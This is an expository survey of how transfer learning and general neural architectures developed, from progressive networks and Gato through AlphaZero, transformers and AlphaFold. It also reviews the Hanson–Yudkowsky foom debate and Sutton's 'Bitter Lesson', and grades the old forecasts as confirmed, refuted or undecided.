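Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, avoided this by never changing the old parameters. Their network gets a new column of layers for each task, and the earlier columns stay frozen. Each layer of the new column takes input from the layer below it and from the corresponding layers of all the old columns:

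h_i^(k) = f( W_i^(k)·h_(i−1)^(k) + Σ_(j<k) U_i^(k:j)·h_(i−1)^(j) )

- *h_i^(k)* is the output of layer i in column k.
- *W* holds the connections within the new column, and *U* holds those from the old columns. Training adjusts both.
- *f* is a simple function that sets negative values to zero.

The new column can use the old features or ignore them. Rusu and colleagues compared its average score during training with that of a network trained from scratch, which counts as 100%. The table gives medians:

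| Method | Altered versions of Pong | Different Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain only the last layer | 7% | 21% | 85% |
| Fine-tune the whole network | 160% | 110% | 112% |
| Progressive network, two columns | 169% | 112% | 115% |

Retraining only the last layer failed badly even between versions of Pong, although the similar method of using fixed features had worked well for photographs. Between different Atari games, progressive networks learned faster than a network trained from scratch in eight of 12 cases and more slowly in two. Fine-tuning helped in five of the 12. Transfer was worst when the column added for the new game relied entirely on the old visual features. These figures are probably optimistic, because they average the best three of 25 runs.

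Progressive networks have two practical drawbacks. Their parameter count grows with the square of the number of tasks, and someone has to specify which task the network should perform.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, kept a single network and made its important parameters harder to change. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

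loss = loss_B + Σ (λ/2)·F_i·(θ_i − θ*_i)²

- *θ_i* is the current value of parameter i, and *θ\*_i* is its value after training on task A.
- *F_i* estimates how much task A depends on that parameter.
- *λ* sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one.

If λ = 2, moving a parameter by 0.1 adds 1 to the loss when F = 100, but only 0.01 when F = 1. Training on B therefore mostly changes parameters that matter little for A.

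Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on sets of ten Atari games, with each agent training on one game at a time and returning to earlier ones. Human-level play earned one point per game. With ordinary training, the total never rose above one point, because agents lost their skill at the other games as they learned a new one. With the penalty, agents learned to play several games, but they still did worse than ten separate networks. The agents also had a few parameters reserved for each game and a separate memory of recent play. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, a replication on handwritten digits, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) again found much less forgetting but slightly less efficient learning on new tasks.

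Kirkpatrick and colleagues mention a widespread belief that catastrophic forgetting is inevitable in neural networks. As a strict limit, that belief is *refuted*. But their Atari experiment measured how well agents retained old games, not whether they learned new ones faster. In his 2017 forecast about transfer, Miles Brundage named two of the methods from this period.

### One network for hundreds of tasks

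A network does not forget earlier tasks if it trains on all its tasks together. Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought this impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the amount of stored data would grow with each one. In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed, Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer called Gato this way on hundreds of tasks. Gato had 1.2 billion parameters and learned from recorded examples of tasks that included playing Atari games, controlling simulated and real robots, conversation and image captioning.

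To measure transfer, they left four tasks out of the training data and then fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on a few demonstrations of each:

- In two simulated control tasks without images, pretraining on everything worked best. Pretraining only on text and images did not help with one task and did harm on the other.
- In a three-dimensional game about collecting apples, pretraining on similar games was enough to get close to the maximum score. Text and images helped too, perhaps because the game looks fairly natural.
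- In the Atari game Boxing, no kind of pretraining helped, and a network trained from scratch seemed to do better.

Reed and colleagues suggested that Boxing looks too different from Gato's training data for transfer to work well. That data was extremely varied, which counts against the simple idea that variety alone is enough for transfer. The data may also have to include something reasonably close to the new task.

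Gato's breadth also hurt its performance on Atari. It beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44 of 51. Reed and colleagues thought a larger model might do better, but they had kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time.

Later work confirmed that agents had difficulty with new Atari games. *REGENT* (2024) reports that an open-source version of Gato had similar problems with unseen games. Another agent, the multi-game decision transformer, needed a million more steps of play to learn a new game.

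### Games since 2022

Transfer works much better between games that have a lot in common. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) predicted that transfer between similar games would reduce the practice an agent needs, though earlier attempts had covered only about a dozen games. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) found significant improvements from transfer between many pairs of variants of the same Atari games.

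DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, generated varied training tasks instead of collecting them. Their agent, AdA, trained in a simulated 3D world with more than 10^40 possible tasks. A task may have hidden rules, such as a yellow sphere and a black cube turning into a purple cube when they come close together. The agent gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds and has to experiment to discover the rules.

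AdA's parameters do not change during these attempts. It adapts through its memory of what has just happened, much as GPT-3 picks up a task from examples in the prompt. During training, software chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at the time. On unseen tasks, AdA adapted about as quickly as trained human players. Among these experiments, this is the best evidence that training on varied tasks can produce an agent that learns new ones quickly. However, the tasks are less varied than the number 10^40 suggests, because they all combine the same kinds of objects and rules, and the tests took place in the same world as the training.

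Recent results are still uneven. *Gym-V* (2026) describes training a model on one of six categories of visual puzzle and testing it on all six. The improvements added up to 33.1 percentage points after training on cognition puzzles and 17.1 after training on geometry. Training on geometry also lowered results on algorithmic puzzles by 1.1 points, possibly because geometry rewards reading the answer off the picture, while algorithmic puzzles require working through steps. In games that take many turns, agents improved mainly at the game they trained on.

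Other agents now start from language models. DeepMind's SIMA 2, from November 2025, uses a Gemini model and can follow instructions in some 3D games it did not train on. Much of this ability probably comes from training on text and pictures, so it is hard to tell how much training on one game helps with another.

The expectation that learning would transfer between similar games is *confirmed*. The broader hope that experience with some games would generally speed up learning of very different ones is *undecided*.

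### Robots since 2022

Gato's clearest success was with robots. The robot arm in its training data always stacked a red object on a blue one. Reed and colleagues then collected 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took less than three hours, and fine-tuned Gato on them. It succeeded in 60% of trials on the real robot, while a network trained from scratch succeeded in one of 200 trials. Gato's fine-tuning data also included some simulated demonstrations of the new task, which may explain part of the difference. The new task was very close to the old one.

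Robot data is much scarcer than text, and most laboratories collect it for a single type of robot. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot, contributed by 21 institutions. In laboratories with little data, a model trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratories' own methods. Where a laboratory had plenty of data, the same model did no better than one trained on that data alone, and only a much larger model gained from the pool. Pretraining on ImageNet had likewise helped most on small datasets.

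In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested robots in homes that were not in the training data, on jobs such as tidying a kitchen or bedroom. Performance improved as the number of homes in the training data increased, and with about 100 homes it approached that of a model trained in the test homes. That is far fewer than the 10,000 levels that Procgen agents needed, but this model had also learned from other robots and from images and text on the web.

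Researchers hoped that training in simulation would carry over to real robots, and this is *confirmed*, at least for particular skills. They also hoped that data from other tasks and other robots would help with a new task. This is *confirmed* in general, but how much the data helps depends on how similar the tasks are and how much data the new robot already has.

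## How general architectures replaced domain-specific systems

In 2011, the leading programs for classifying photographs, transcribing speech and translating French shared few parts. By 2017, neural networks led all three fields, and most of the hand-designed parts were gone. This change required little transfer between fields, since each still trained its own networks on its own data.

### Hand-designed image features

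The winners of the first two ImageNet contests worked in roughly three steps:

1. Software described many small patches of a photograph with a fixed recipe. The best-known recipe, SIFT, records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction.
2. Another procedure combined the patch descriptions into one long list of numbers. A Fisher vector, for example, records how a photograph's patches differ from typical ones.
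3. A fairly simple classifier learned from labelled photographs to score this list for each category.

In earlier systems, only the last step learned from the labels. The 2012 winner, a network by Krizhevsky and his co-authors, learned every stage together, starting from raw colour values. The table combines results from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). An answer counts as wrong if the right category is not among the program's five guesses.

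| Year | Winning method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | SIFT and other hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Fisher vectors | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Several convolutional networks, averaged | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, a deeper convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet, deeper still | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on the ImageNet classification test. The runner-up in the 2012 competition still used Fisher vectors and had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. In 2013 the vast majority of teams entered convolutional networks, and by 2014 almost all did.

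Object detection took a little longer. The winning detector in 2013 still relied on hand-designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to rescore its results.

### The staged speech recogniser

A traditional speech recogniser had separate parts for sounds and words:

1. Signal-processing software cut the recording into short slices and calculated hand-chosen features of each.
2. An acoustic model estimated how well the slices matched each phoneme, a basic sound such as the "k" in "cat". A hidden Markov model handled the order and duration of the sounds.
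3. A pronunciation dictionary linked phonemes to words.
4. A language model, trained separately on text, estimated how plausible each sequence of words was.

The recogniser used Bayes' rule to combine the acoustic and language models, as *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011) describes. It searched for the words W that maximised P(recording | W) × P(W), the probability of the recording given the words times the probability of the words.

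In speech recognition, neural networks first replaced only the acoustic model. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports that the word error rate on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, fell from 43% in 1995 to 19.3% in 2000 and 8.0% with IBM's system, compared with an estimated 4% for people. IBM's system used several neural networks but still had separate acoustic and language models.

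Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Speech*, went further and trained a recurrent network to turn sound directly into letters. The system needed no pronunciation dictionary or phonemes. It also had no specially designed components for background noise or different speakers, because the network learned to handle these from varied training data. It got 16.0% of words wrong on the full Switchboard test set, the best published result at the time. IBM's 8.0% probably covers only the easier part of that set, so the two figures are not directly comparable, and they don't show that Deep Speech had overtaken the best staged systems by 2015.

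Its simplicity was a clearer advantage. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) used the same approach for English and Mandarin, two very different languages. The system was competitive with human transcribers on several standard datasets.

### Phrase-based translation

Before neural networks, the main approach to machine translation was to assemble sentences from stored phrases:

1. Software matched words in millions of sentences with the corresponding words in human translations.
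2. From these matches it built a table of phrase pairs, with a probability for each.
3. Separate models scored the order of the phrases and the fluency of the result.
4. A search program looked for the combination of phrases with the best total score.

In 2016, Google replaced its phrase-based translation system with one that used an LSTM to read the source sentence and another to write the translation, choosing at each step which source words to draw on. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports roughly 60% fewer errors than the phrase-based system on several popular language pairs, based on comparisons by human raters.

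That was a company's assessment of its own product, but independent evidence supports it. In *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017), people marked every error in the output of three systems, and the neural one made 54% fewer errors than the phrase-based one. At the main annual translation contest in 2016, neural systems significantly outperformed phrase-based ones in eight of the nine language directions where teams entered them.

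### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's Go programs removed human knowledge in stages, which makes it easier to see how much each part mattered:

| Program | Dropped | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–2016) | Hand-written rules for judging positions | Expert games, handcrafted features, rules of Go, tree search |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Expert games, handcrafted features | Rules, board symmetries, board-shaped inputs, tree search, self-play |
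| AlphaZero (2017) | Board symmetries, most tuning for each game | Rules, board-shaped inputs, tree search, self-play |
| MuZero (2019) | Rules inside the tree search | Legal moves in the current position, board-shaped inputs, tree search, self-play |

AlphaGo had two networks, one to suggest moves and one to estimate who was winning. The first learned from 30 million positions in human games. A tree search used both networks to explore continuations, and also played fast simulated games, called rollouts, to the end. The program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

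Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself. It started from random play and repeated these steps:

1. For each position, a single network gives a probability p for every move and an estimate v of the result.
2. A tree search uses these to explore 1,600 continuations. The share of visits each move receives becomes an improved probability, π.
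3. The program chooses a move using π and plays on to the end, where the rules give the result z, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π·log p + c·‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the network predicted the result, and the second is small when its move probabilities match those from the search. The third discourages large parameters. If the network gives a good move a probability of 10% but the search spends 40% of its visits on it, training moves the network's probability towards 40%, and the next search starts from a better guess.

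After three days of training on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master, a successor to the Lee Sedol version, by 89 to 11. DeepMind's figure of four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, covers only the machine that played the matches. Training took 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute.

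The 100–0 result is poor evidence for the value of dropping human knowledge, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. AlphaGo Master is a more useful comparison because it had the same network design and learning algorithm as Zero, but started from human games and kept the handcrafted features and rollouts. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the version that played Lee Sedol scored 3,739, Master 4,858 and Zero 5,185. Master therefore achieved about three quarters of Zero's improvement while still using human knowledge. Master and Zero may also have differed in how long they trained.

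Tree search mattered more than any part DeepMind dropped. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of only 3,055, slightly below that of the version that beat Fan Hui.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson soon disagreed about what AlphaGo Zero implied for general methods. In 2019, the computer scientist Richard Sutton used computer Go as an example in his essay "The Bitter Lesson".

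### AlphaZero and MuZero

Go suits convolutional networks well because the same pattern of stones usually has the same effect anywhere on the board, and rotating the board changes nothing. Chess suits them less well, since pawns move only forwards and a queen can cross the board in one move. The strongest chess programs relied on features designed with the help of grandmasters, such as pawn structure and king safety, and on alpha-beta search, which skips moves that cannot affect the choice.

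Earlier attempts to learn chess with neural networks had kept much of this. For example, NeuroChess, from the 1990s, used 175 handcrafted features and won 13% of its games against a conventional program. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed both the features and the alpha-beta search. AlphaZero used the same algorithm, network architecture and nearly all the same settings for chess, Go and shogi, or Japanese chess. It played 100 games against a leading program in each:

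| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Training time | Self-play games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 9 hours | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 12 hours | 24 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 | – | 40 | 34 hours | 21 million |

The short training times are misleading, because 5,000 TPUs generated the games and another 64 trained the networks. Generating the chess games would have taken a single TPU about five years.

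AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Some chess programmers objected that the match conditions, such as a small memory for stored positions, had handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind later ran a 1,000-game match under conditions closer to those of a tournament, and AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

*Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing system can be both general and strong. AlphaZero's method was general, but each game's network started from random parameters, so nothing learned in chess transferred to shogi. The chess network could not take a Go position as input, because its input format was an 8 × 8 board with six kinds of piece and information about castling.

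AlphaZero still used the exact rules during its search to work out the position after each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced those calculations with a learned model. MuZero converts the current position into a list of numbers and predicts a new list for each imagined move. The lists only have to be good enough to predict the best move, the eventual result and any points scored on the way, so MuZero does not have to reconstruct the board.

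MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also played 57 Atari games, where its search had no exact simulator to use. Its median score on those games was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for the previous best system, on a scale where a human tester scores 100%.

MuZero did not learn entirely without the rules, because it still received from the real game the legal moves in the current position and who had won. It also needed 20 billion frames of practice for each Atari game, or more than ten years of continuous play.

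### One network for eight tasks

In *One Model To Learn Them All* (June 2017), Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues at Google tried a stronger form of generality by training a single network on eight tasks at once. The tasks were speech recognition, image classification, image captioning, grammatical parsing and four directions of translation (Google Research, *MultiModel*). Small separate networks converted images, sound and text into a common form, and a shared network did most of the remaining processing.

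The results were well below those of specialised networks. Translation scores use BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | Joint network | Best specialised result |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, right answer among five guesses | 86% | 95% |
| English to German | 21.2 | 26.0 |
| English to French | 30.5 | 40.5 |

Kaiser and colleagues had done little tuning, so they also compared the joint network with copies of the same design trained on one task each. Joint training made little difference on large datasets but helped on small ones. It raised the share of sentences parsed without any mistake from 11.7% to 14.5%. Adding only ImageNet to the parsing data raised it to 12.7%, although photographs have no obvious connection with grammar. Some computations may be useful for both tasks, or the extra data may simply have reduced overfitting.

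Google Research predicted that multipurpose models would be the next step in deep learning and would eventually solve tasks that narrowly trained networks could not. Current chatbots can answer spoken questions about photographs, which confirms the prediction about new tasks. But calling these models the next step was premature, because the next major advance came from pretraining on text alone. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) gives Kaiser's 2017 network as an example of a multipurpose model, and its next examples, including Gato, date from 2021 and 2022.

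### The transformer from text to images

Four days before Kaiser's paper appeared, the same seven researchers and one colleague had published the transformer. They designed it for translation, and it scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German, more than two points above the previous best. Training took three and a half days on eight graphics processors.

A transformer computes three lists of numbers for each word i, called a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The word then draws on every word j with the weight

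w_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ_l exp(q_i·k_l/√d)

and its output is Σ_j w_ij·v_j. Here d is the length of each query, and the sum over l covers all the words. The weights depend on how well queries match keys, and no term requires neighbouring words to matter more than distant ones. Developers have to add information about word order to the input.

In 2020, researchers at Google applied nearly the same design to photographs. They cut each image into small squares, typically 16 pixels across, and treated the squares as words. This vision transformer lacked most of a convolutional network's built-in assumptions about images and had to learn them from data, so its results depended heavily on the size of the pretraining set. The table compares a large vision transformer with a large convolutional network, also from Google, by their accuracy on ImageNet:

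| Pretraining images | Vision transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 76.5% | 81.3% |
| 14 million | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| 300 million | 87.8% | 87.5% |

The convolutional network's assumptions gave it an advantage of about five percentage points when both models were pretrained on 1.3 million images, but no measurable advantage with 14 million. With 300 million images, from the same Google collection that Sun and colleagues had used in 2017, the transformer was slightly ahead. An even larger transformer reached 88.6% accuracy using about a quarter of the convolutional network's pretraining compute.

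Altering the training photographs, as well as adding more, could substitute for built-in assumptions. Within months, researchers at Facebook trained a medium-sized vision transformer on ImageNet alone and reached about 83% accuracy, compared with 78% for Google's version. Much of the improvement came from cropping, distorting and mixing the photographs. These changes teach a network that a shifted or recoloured dog is still a dog, so some of the human knowledge had moved from the architecture into the data. Convolutional networks also remained competitive. In 2022, another group at Meta, Facebook's parent company, modernised one and matched the leading transformers of similar size.

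Transformers then spread to other kinds of data. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, recognises speech with a fairly standard transformer trained on 680,000 hours of recordings, and Gato used a transformer to play games and control robots. In translation, general-purpose language models now compete with dedicated systems. The expectation that general architectures would displace hand-designed pipelines is *confirmed* for vision, speech and translation.

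### Where specialised design persists

In chess, the specialised program Stockfish recovered and has won most of the major computer championships since 2020. That year, its developers added a small neural network designed for chess. After each move, the program recalculates only the part of the network's first layer that the move affects, so it can still examine millions of positions a second on ordinary processors. The developers removed the last of the handcrafted evaluation in 2023 but kept alpha-beta search.

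Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero's success called into question the widespread belief that alpha-beta search was inherently better for chess. The question is still undecided. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the best alpha-beta program of its day, but alpha-beta search did better once it had a learned evaluation. Some of Stockfish's training data came from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, so the specialised program also benefited from the general method.

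Predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence is a harder test for general architectures. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques might apply to it. But a program can score a game of Go from the rules, whereas checking a predicted protein structure may take months in a laboratory. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which achieved a breakthrough in 2020, learned from about 170,000 known structures instead of self-play.

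AlphaFold 2 used the attention mechanism from transformers, surrounded by a great deal of knowledge about proteins:

- It searched databases for related proteins. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein often change together over the course of evolution, so comparing sequences gives clues about the shape.
- It kept a table of relationships between pairs of amino acids and updated them in groups of three, because the distances between any three points must be consistent.
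- Its last stage placed the amino acids in space in a way that did not depend on how the protein was turned.

Researchers have since removed some of these parts. In 2022, Meta's ESMFold replaced the database search with a language model trained on protein sequences. ESMFold was much faster but less accurate on average. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 dropped the special treatment of rotation and relied less on related proteins, but kept the updates in groups of three.

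Apple's SimpleFold, from September 2025, went furthest, using standard transformer layers with up to 3 billion parameters and no table of pairs. It came close to AlphaFold 2 on standard tests but did not overtake it. However, most of its roughly 9 million training structures were predictions from earlier systems, chiefly AlphaFold, so much of what this general architecture learned came from a specialised one. It is still unclear whether general architectures will displace specialised ones in this field.

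## The dispute over whether general methods would win

By 2019 general architectures had replaced hand-designed systems in several fields, but researchers and commentators disagreed about what would follow. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued since 2008 about whether a few insights into AI design could put one project far ahead of everyone else. The computer scientist Richard Sutton claimed in 2019 that general methods work best in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that such methods only move the human work elsewhere. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford, expected general techniques to produce many specialised systems instead of a single general one.

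### Hanson and Yudkowsky on architecture and knowledge

In this debate, "architecture" means the general design of a thinking system, and "content" means what it knows about particular subjects. A 2023 review of the two men's predictions, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, quotes the debate at length. Yudkowsky argued as follows:

1. Humans do science and chimpanzees do not. Human brains are about four times as large, but most of the difference probably lies in their algorithms.
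2. Perhaps ten insights into architecture separated the AI of the time from human ability.
3. A system with the right architecture could quickly work out knowledge that people took centuries to collect.
4. It could also improve its own design, and it would have trouble passing these improvements to systems built differently.
5. One project could therefore outgrow everyone else within weeks or even hours. The two men called this "foom".

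Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, gave his reasons for expecting the opposite:

1. Most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Innovations that help in many fields are rare, and they usually need many small supporting ones.
2. Intelligence covers nearly all mental tasks, so no single insight is likely to improve all of it greatly.
3. Most successes in AI had come when cheaper hardware let researchers apply old methods more vigorously, or when they combined many small contributions.
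4. Advanced AI would therefore owe its abilities mainly to a vast amount of content and computing power, and no team could go from tiny to dominant in a few weeks.

Hanson accepted that a powerful enough insight could have the effect Yudkowsky described, if it let one system find further insights faster than all other teams combined, but he thought such insights were quite rare. He also explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees differently. He argued that language let humans pass on what they learned, and that culture brings little benefit until a species can accumulate enough of it. On this account, humans took over the world without any large advantage in brain architecture.

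### Cyc and AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 Hanson praised Cyc, a database of everyday facts that people entered by hand in a form that software could reason with. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, believed that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge. He also thought that programs would be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing.

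Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play exactly as well as before, but he argued that Cyc would retain little beyond some simple mathematics. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc still didn't learn fast, and suggested that it might have too little content or the wrong kind. Language models later learned from books and web pages without any help from Cyc, so Hanson's expectation is *refuted*.

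In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which had learned Go without human games, as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. He argued that the program had become stronger without centuries of human knowledge about Go. A single laboratory had built it with a simple design, whereas he understood Hanson to say that such a system would need components from many firms. Go programs had also gone from never threatening a professional to far surpassing all of them in about two years, without any program redesigning itself.

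AlphaGo Master made most of the same improvement as AlphaGo Zero while still using human games, so much of the gain came from the better network and learning algorithm that the two programs shared. This weakens the case against human knowledge but supports Yudkowsky's view that architecture matters.

Hanson replied in October 2017 that AlphaGo Zero was another general tool of a familiar kind. Sorting algorithms and linear regression were also simple, general and superhuman at their tasks, but they had not brought anyone close to human-level AI. Most software combines many such tools, and most of the work is managing the resulting complexity. Hanson argued that finding one more tool is little evidence about whether a handful will ever be enough for human-level AI. He wanted to look at how complex the strongest broad systems were instead.

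He had answered a similar claim about an earlier Go program by comparing firms with nations. One innovation can transform a firm's product, but it rarely makes much difference to a whole economy, which combines the work of many firms. In his view, a Go program is about as broad as an ordinary software product, while human-level AI would need abilities as varied as a nation's. He asked those who disagreed to compile a dataset of software projects and innovations, and to show that some kinds of AI produce unusually large and general gains. Nobody appears to have done so, which leaves his claim about the size of innovations in AI undecided.

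Language models are a better test than Go because they are much broader. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than even he had argued, and that Hanson's view implied it should not exist. The 2023 review found no clear statement of this disagreement in the original debate. Yudkowsky had predicted that human-level AI would work across many fields, which is not the same as predicting that a simple architecture would. GPT-3 is evidence against the idea that broad ability requires a complicated design, but it does not count as a successful forecast for either man.

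### "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, based his case on 70 years of AI research. His argument explains why researchers keep choosing the approach that eventually loses:

1. Over the length of a typical project, the available computation is roughly fixed, so building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system.
2. The cost of computation falls exponentially. Within a somewhat longer period, researchers have vastly more of it.
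3. Search and learning improve with more computation. Built-in knowledge eventually stops helping, and it complicates a system in ways that make extra computation harder to use.
4. Search and learning therefore win in the end.

The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In the 1970s, statistical speech recognition methods based on hidden Markov models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Deep networks later replaced the hidden Markov models, so a method that is general by one decade's standards can be specialised by another's.

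Sutton also advised researchers to stop building in their ideas about space, objects or symmetries, and to build only methods that can discover such things. This advice goes further than the history he described supports, because he acknowledged that the best vision networks still used convolution and certain invariances, which are assumptions about space.

Six days later, Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, began with this point. People had designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and he estimated that learning this from data would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. His other objections were:

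- Networks lacked knowledge that would help them. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red, but the colour a camera records varies greatly with the light.
- Collecting and labelling enough photographs to teach a network about colour would also be a way of building in knowledge. So would choosing an architecture and a training procedure for each problem.
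- People can learn from a handful of examples. Training on billions of them had become too expensive for individuals and even large university departments.
- Chips were improving more slowly. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20.

Brooks concluded that researchers should compare methods by their total cost, including the human ingenuity that goes into data, networks and chips.

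Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, replied to Sutton in April 2019 that the need for built-in assumptions depends on the amount of data. A network with plenty of data can learn what it needs, which makes those assumptions unnecessary or even harmful, but when data is scarce, human knowledge has to supply what the data doesn't. Go suits Sutton's argument unusually well because a program can generate as many games as training requires, whereas a hospital with a few hundred scans can't generate more.

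### How much human design remained

The vision transformer of 2020 came close to the experiment that Brooks had thought would take too much compute. It lacked most of a convolutional network's built-in assumptions about images, though it still processed every square of a picture in the same way. When trained on enough images, its largest version outperformed a large convolutional network with far less pretraining compute, so Brooks's estimate of the extra compute is *refuted*.

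The same experiment supports Welling's claim that human knowledge matters most when data is scarce, because the convolutional network did better with fewer images. AlphaFold 2 also supports it, since it combined a small set of known protein structures with a great deal of built-in knowledge. However, pretraining on other data can sometimes substitute for that knowledge.

As a forecast, Sutton's central claim is *confirmed* for vision, speech and translation, where learned features have replaced most hand-written ones. His stronger claim, that built-in knowledge eventually holds a field back, is *undecided*. Stockfish, for example, still combines a learned evaluation with a search method designed for games like chess.

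Brooks was right that computation does not remove the need for human ingenuity, since developers still choose the data, the objective and the training procedure. But designing a network for each problem became much less common as transformers spread, so the same ingenuity now applies to many more tasks. He also expected rising costs to make progress through more computation unsustainable. That forecast is *refuted* so far, because computation has kept getting cheaper and companies have spent far more on it than universities could.

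Hanson and Sutton agreed on the importance of computation. Hanson's remark about applying old methods more vigorously fairly describes much of deep learning. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter more than hardware. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, so the guess is *undecided*. But a fast graphics card from 2008, performing 10^12 operations a second, would have needed about 9,500 years to train GPT-3.

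One reader of the 2023 review defended Yudkowsky with a thought experiment. Researchers in 2008 might have invented transformers if someone had sent them modern graphics processors, but if they had received the transformer paper instead, they would have known how to use the hardware they had and would have had a reason to buy more. The example illustrates that computation and algorithms depend on each other, but the expectation that computation would be secondary is still *refuted* for the AI systems that developers have built.

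### Dependence on human text

Richard Sutton doubts that his essay "The Bitter Lesson" supports training ever larger language models, though many people cite it for that purpose. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that these models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, just as more general systems overtook earlier ones built on human knowledge.

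Sutton's objection to language models is mainly about goals and feedback. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, whereas an agent that learns from experience tries an action, observes the result, and receives a reward that indicates whether the action was good. He also wants systems to keep learning while in use.

Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point for such an agent, because its knowledge of human behaviour would help it succeed often enough to learn from rewards. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that in his experience researchers who start from human knowledge become attached to it and lose to people who don't. The development of reasoning models since 2024 is some evidence against this claim about researchers' habits. Their developers applied reinforcement learning to pretrained language models and made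 large gains, at least in mathematics and programming.

In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) argues that scaling has made language models more dependent on human work. She points out that Sutton's essay warns researchers against building their own knowledge into a system but says little about the knowledge other people put into the training data. A Go program can generate games of uniform quality using only computation, whereas people have to write texts, and the quality of a text depends on why its author wrote it. Synthetic text, which a model produces for training other models, does not remove this dependence because the first model learned from people. Sutton also rejects synthetic data, according to an article in The Next Web about the industry's shortage of training data.

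Rogers also compares selecting training data with the old practice of writing rules by hand. Developers now choose data partly for how much it improves scores on particular tests. This covers common cases well, but rare ones remain hard to find and fix. According to the 2023 review, the report on Google's PaLM 2 language model credits more people with work on data (18) than with work on architecture, a small sign of how much work the data takes.

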